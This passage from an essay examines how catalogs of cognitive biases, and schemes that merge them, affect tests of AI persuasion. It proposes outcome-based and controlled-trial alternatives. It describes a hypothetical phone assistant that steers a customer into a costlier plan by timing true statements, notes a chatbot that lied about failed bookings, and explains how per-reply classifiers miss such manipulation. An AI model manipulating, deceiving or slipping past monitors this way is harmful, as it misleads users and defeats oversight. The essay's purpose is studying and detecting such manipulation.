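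They explained status quo bias the same way, since the disadvantages of a change weigh more than its advantages. One of their examples is default car insurance. New Jersey's standard policy was cheaper and limited the driver's right to sue, while Pennsylvania's cost more and included the full right. Researchers described New Jersey's system to one group and Pennsylvania's to another. In the first group, 23 percent chose to buy the full right, and in the second, 53 percent chose to keep it. On this account, loss aversion, the endowment effect, status quo bias and the default effect belong in a single entry.

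If that is correct, people who are more loss averse should also show a larger endowment effect. *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay, and Loss Aversion* (Chapman, Dean and colleagues, 2023) tested for this link among 4,000 American adults, using lottery tickets so that both measures concerned money. It found little evidence of the link, even after allowing for measurement error. People's selling prices were also almost unrelated to their buying prices, so even the endowment effect may combine two separate tendencies. Two other studies did find the link, one among students and one in Germany with a physical object. The four entries may therefore share a cause only in some people.

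*Differences in decisions affected by cognitive biases* found no correlations between susceptibility to anchoring, framing and two other biases, and interpreted this as a sign of separate psychological processes. This evidence is weaker because most measures of a person's susceptibility to anchoring are unreliable, which can hide a real correlation.

Researchers have also tried to estimate from data how many tendencies there are. Chapman, Dean and colleagues (2023), in *Econographics*, reduced 21 measured behaviors to six components. Stango and Zinman, in *We are all behavioral, more or less*, reduced 17 biases and three standard preference measures to four factors, whereas an earlier version, Stango and Zinman (2020), had reduced 29 measures to eight. The number depends partly on what researchers choose to measure. These methods also rely on differences between people, so they would miss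 a bias to which everyone was equally prone, because it would not correlate with anything, even though a persuader could use it on everyone.

### Schemes that merge the entries

Oeberst and Imhoff (2023), in *Toward Parsimony in Bias Research*, derive 17 biases from six basic beliefs combined with confirmation bias, the tendency to process information in ways that fit what one already believes. One of the beliefs is "I make correct assessments of the world." People who hold it will tend to think that bias mainly affects others (the bias blind spot) and that news reports that contradict their views are slanted (hostile media bias). If the theory is right, getting people to look for evidence against the belief should weaken both biases. Oeberst and Imhoff don't claim that their list is exhaustive, and they leave out the heuristics from Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 article.

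A rival scheme appeared the same year, based on people's tendency to make their beliefs and evidence cohere. Oeberst, Mischkowski and Imhoff (2025) compare the two schemes in *Belief-Consistent Information Processing or Coherence-Based Reasoning* and warn of the "jangle fallacy", treating one thing as two because it has two names. People can make this mistake about theories that merge biases as well as about the biases themselves.

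In 2002, Kahneman and Shane Frederick proposed another scheme, attribute substitution, in which people answer an easier question instead of a hard one. For example, one group of Americans offered more for travel insurance against death in a terrorist attack than another group did for insurance against death from any cause, perhaps because they judged how frightened they were instead of how likely they were to die. The scheme covers both representativeness, where people judge similarity instead of probability, and availability, where they judge ease of recall instead of frequency.

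The most ambitious recent attempt is Kopp (2026), in *Weighting Bayesian information in human judgment under uncertainty*, which explains many biases with one number, γ, between 0 and 1:

log odds after the evidence = γ × (log odds before it) + (1 − γ) × (log of the evidence's factor)

Bayes' rule adds the two terms at full weight. In Kopp's theory, a high γ makes people cling to what they started with, which produces anchoring, confirmation bias and status quo bias. A low γ makes them overreact to vivid evidence, which produces representativeness and availability.

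The 1974 experiment with engineers and lawyers shows how much γ has to vary to fit people's answers. Participants knew that 70 of the 100 professionals were engineers. An irrelevant personality sketch has a factor of 1, whose logarithm is 0, so they should still have answered 70 percent after reading one. They answered 50 percent, which requires a γ of 0. With no sketch they answered 70 percent, which requires a γ of 1. A γ of one half, which Kopp treats as roughly Bayesian, would give about 60 percent after the sketch.

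Kopp expects γ to change with the situation and predicts that the influence of vivid evidence will eventually fade in informative settings but persist in noisy ones. Without predictions like this, γ would only redescribe each error after the fact. *A Neural Network Framework for Cognitive Bias* similarly objects that researchers who explain biases by limited mental capacity often infer the limit from the biases themselves.

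### How double counting changes a score

Suppose a catalog has ten entries: loss aversion, the endowment effect, status quo bias, the default effect, anchoring, availability, representativeness, confirmation bias, the bias blind spot and hostile media bias. A tester scores two chatbots by how many entries their messages match. Chatbot A tells customers that the premium plan from their free trial is now theirs to keep unless they cancel, which matches the first four entries. Chatbot B opens with an inflated price and tells a vivid story about a stranded traveler, which matches anchoring and availability.

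| Scheme | Entries it merges | Entries left | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Loss aversion (Kahneman and colleagues) | Loss aversion, endowment effect, status quo bias, default effect | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Basic beliefs (Oeberst and Imhoff) | Confirmation bias, bias blind spot, hostile media bias | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Attribute substitution | Availability, representativeness | 9 | 4 | 2 |
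| Weighting (Kopp) | Anchoring, status quo bias and confirmation bias; availability and representativeness | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| The first three schemes together | All the groups in those schemes | 4 | 1 | 2 |

Chatbot A looks either twice or half as manipulative as chatbot B, depending on the scheme. Two schemes leave seven entries but put status quo bias in different groups. A company could also cut chatbot A's score from 4 to 0 by rewriting one message.

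A tester can avoid this problem without settling the psychology by treating entries as one when the same change to the message removes their effect. If customers stop drifting into the premium plan once they have to ask for it in neutral words, the tester has found one problem, even if the catalog lists it under several names. The number of customers who end up with the wrong plan would still be a better score than any count of entries.

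### Registers of software flaws and fuzzing

Software security has a similar problem with lists. Public registers list known flaws, and scanning tools can check a company's software for them. A scan that relies on a register can't find a flaw that nobody has reported. Security researchers therefore also use fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of unexpected inputs, such as a file with letters where a date should be, and records which ones make it crash. The tester doesn't have to know beforehand what is wrong with the program, and can add any new flaw to a register.

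Some tests of AI persuasion likewise let the tester see whether the persuader succeeded without naming its technique. El-Sayed and colleagues describe "Make Me Say", a game from OpenAI in which one AI system tries to get another, which plays a human, to say a secret word without arousing its suspicion. They also planned tests in which models would try to persuade real people to do something harmless, such as download a fake virus.

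Outside such games, success is much harder to recognize. A crash is nearly always a fault, but someone who buys an expensive phone plan may want it. A fuzzer can also restart the program and try again from the same state, whereas a person remembers the last attempt and may have learned from it. Because people differ more than copies of a program do, one successful attempt doesn't show how many other people are at risk.

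The biggest difference is that a software company can fix a flaw in its code and send the repair to every customer, but nobody can do this for a flaw in human judgment. Warning people is a poor substitute. Oeberst and Imhoff cite many studies in which people failed to correct a bias even though they knew about it, wanted to avoid it and had the chance to. Deliberately looking for arguments against one's own view reduces several biases, including anchoring, but people seldom do this unprompted. Some vulnerabilities are also worth keeping, such as the habit of returning favors. Repairs usually have to be made to the AI system or the way it presents choices, for instance by making it show the full yearly price before a customer agrees.

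### Why combinations defeat a list

Even if nobody ever invented another technique, testing each entry separately would not be enough if techniques work differently in combination. A persuader with 20 techniques who uses three different ones in a row has 20 choices for the first, 19 for the second and 18 for the third:

20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 sequences

The proposed test with phone contracts would need about 1,470 people per version. At that size, testing the 20 techniques separately would take about 29,400 people, plus a comparison group, and testing every sequence would take about ten million people. A persuader doesn't need to try every sequence, because it can drop those that start badly and needs only one that works.

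A tester who measured the 20 techniques separately could not predict the effect of every combination by adding the results, because order matters for some of them. A small request looks like a concession only if it follows a large one. The adversary that learned to play the investing game had to repay generously before it could profit from betraying its partner. El-Sayed and colleagues say that the risk from a mechanism probably depends on which features a model combines, and they leave these interactions to future research.

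A list could cover every sequence if its entries were general enough. However, an entry like "choosing what to say and when to say it" covers nearly anything a chatbot could do with words, including every honest answer. Merging biases into a few broad principles has the same drawback. Kopp's γ applies to almost any change of belief, so a tester can't use it to look for a particular message. The fifth premise therefore fails for any list specific enough to use as a checklist. Such a list may still name many of the biases a persuader would exploit, but testing for each one separately doesn't test what a persuader can do by combining them.

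### Four ways to look for the same manipulation

Testers can organize their search around named biases, damage to the person's decision, the persuader's incentives, or a measured change compared with a control group. An example shows how much the choice matters. A phone company's assistant earns a reward whenever a customer moves from a $30 monthly plan to a $55 one. One customer has never run out of data on the $30 plan, so switching would cost her $300 a year for very little. Over four weeks the assistant sends her four statements, all of them true:

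| Day | Statement | When it arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Your $30 plan has covered everything you used in the past year. | As she boards a flight |
| 9 | Calls on the $55 plan get priority when the network is busy. | An hour after one of her calls drops |
| 24 | You have used 80 percent of this month's data. | While she is streaming a film |
| 28 | The $55 plan will cost new customers $60 from Friday. | On her payday |

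She switches on day 28. The assistant told her the fact that should have stopped her, but it did so when she was least likely to think about it. Even the warning that she had used 80 percent of her data gave her no reason to switch, because she would normally have used that much by day 24 of a 30-day month.

An honest assistant could send either message at the same moment, even though a tester with a catalog of biases might connect the dropped call with availability and the price rise with scarcity. Right after a dropped call is a sensible time to explain call priority, and the first message even argues against switching. A catalog might also say that people give recent information more weight, but some information comes last in every conversation, including honest ones.

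El-Sayed and colleagues propose automating this kind of search with classifiers built on their list of mechanisms. A developer could give a language model the definitions and ask it to label manipulative text, or train it on labeled examples, typically between 100 and 10,000. The classifier could then block manipulative replies or provide a reward during training so that the chatbot learns to avoid them. They admit that classifiers given only a few examples are a "feeble defence" against someone determined to get manipulative text out of a model. They also acknowledge that human raters may not notice manipulation or may even prefer it, as with flattery. A classifier trained on those raters' labels would learn to miss the same manipulation.

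Even with better labels, a classifier that checked one reply at a time would miss the problem with the phone company's assistant, because nothing is wrong with any single reply. It would need the whole month of messages, along with the dropped call, the flight and the payday. Using the classifier as a reward might make the problem worse, because penalizing recognizable pressure while still rewarding sales would encourage a chatbot to rely on timing.

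A tester could instead check whether the customer understood her choice when she made it. The draft of the EU's ban that El-Sayed and colleagues quote uses a similar test, whether a technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision. Just before customers confirm the switch, the tester could ask how often their current plan ran out in the past year. If the assistant's customers get this wrong more often than people who saw the same four statements together on one page, the timing has left them less well informed.

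This works without a name for the technique, and it suits slow persuasion, which El-Sayed and colleagues warn can happen in steps too small to notice. But the tester has to judge the month as a whole, because each statement would pass as rational persuasion on its own. The question could also miss some of the harm. A customer might remember that her old plan was always enough and still switch because the deadline fell on her payday.

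El-Sayed and colleagues cite an account by Carroll and colleagues that describes AI manipulation in terms of incentives, intent, covertness and harm. Incentives are often the easiest of these to check early, because a tester with access to the company's records can see what the company rewards before the assistant talks to anyone. Here, the reward for upgrades is a reason for suspicion. The tester could move the reward to the $30 plan, retrain the assistant and see whether the reassuring message moves from the flight to the payday.

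An incentive to manipulate isn't proof of manipulation, because almost every seller has one and many still give good advice. A company can also create one by accident, as when a chatbot trained on users' approval learned to lie about failed bookings. Outsiders such as regulators or journalists often can't find out what a company rewarded.

The most direct test is to measure the effect of the assistant's timing against a control group. Suppose the $30 plan suits 2,000 customers because they use little data. The tester lets the assistant choose the order and timing of the four statements for half of them, and sends the same statements to the other half in random order at random times. If 12 percent of the first group and 8 percent of the second switch, the difference is 4 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from about 1.4 to 6.6. Because both groups got the same facts, the difference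 must come from order and timing. At $300 each, the 40 extra customers would pay $12,000 a year in total.

The trial can't identify which 40 of the 120 customers who switched did so because of the timing, so it would be weak evidence in any one customer's complaint. It could also miss manipulation aimed at a few people. If the assistant steered only the most trusting 2 percent, the difference between the groups would be at most 2 percentage points, and a trial of this size would miss it more often than not. A comparison with a third group that got no messages would measure the effect of the whole campaign, including any useful information in it.

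Such a trial takes a month and 2,000 customers, some of whom may pay for a plan they don't need, so testers can't run one for every assistant. Incentives can help them decide which assistants to test first. If a trial finds an effect, testers still have to work out how to stop it, for example by resending the day 2 message on day 28, just before the customer decides. A named bias can suggest which change to try first, and another trial can show whether it worked.
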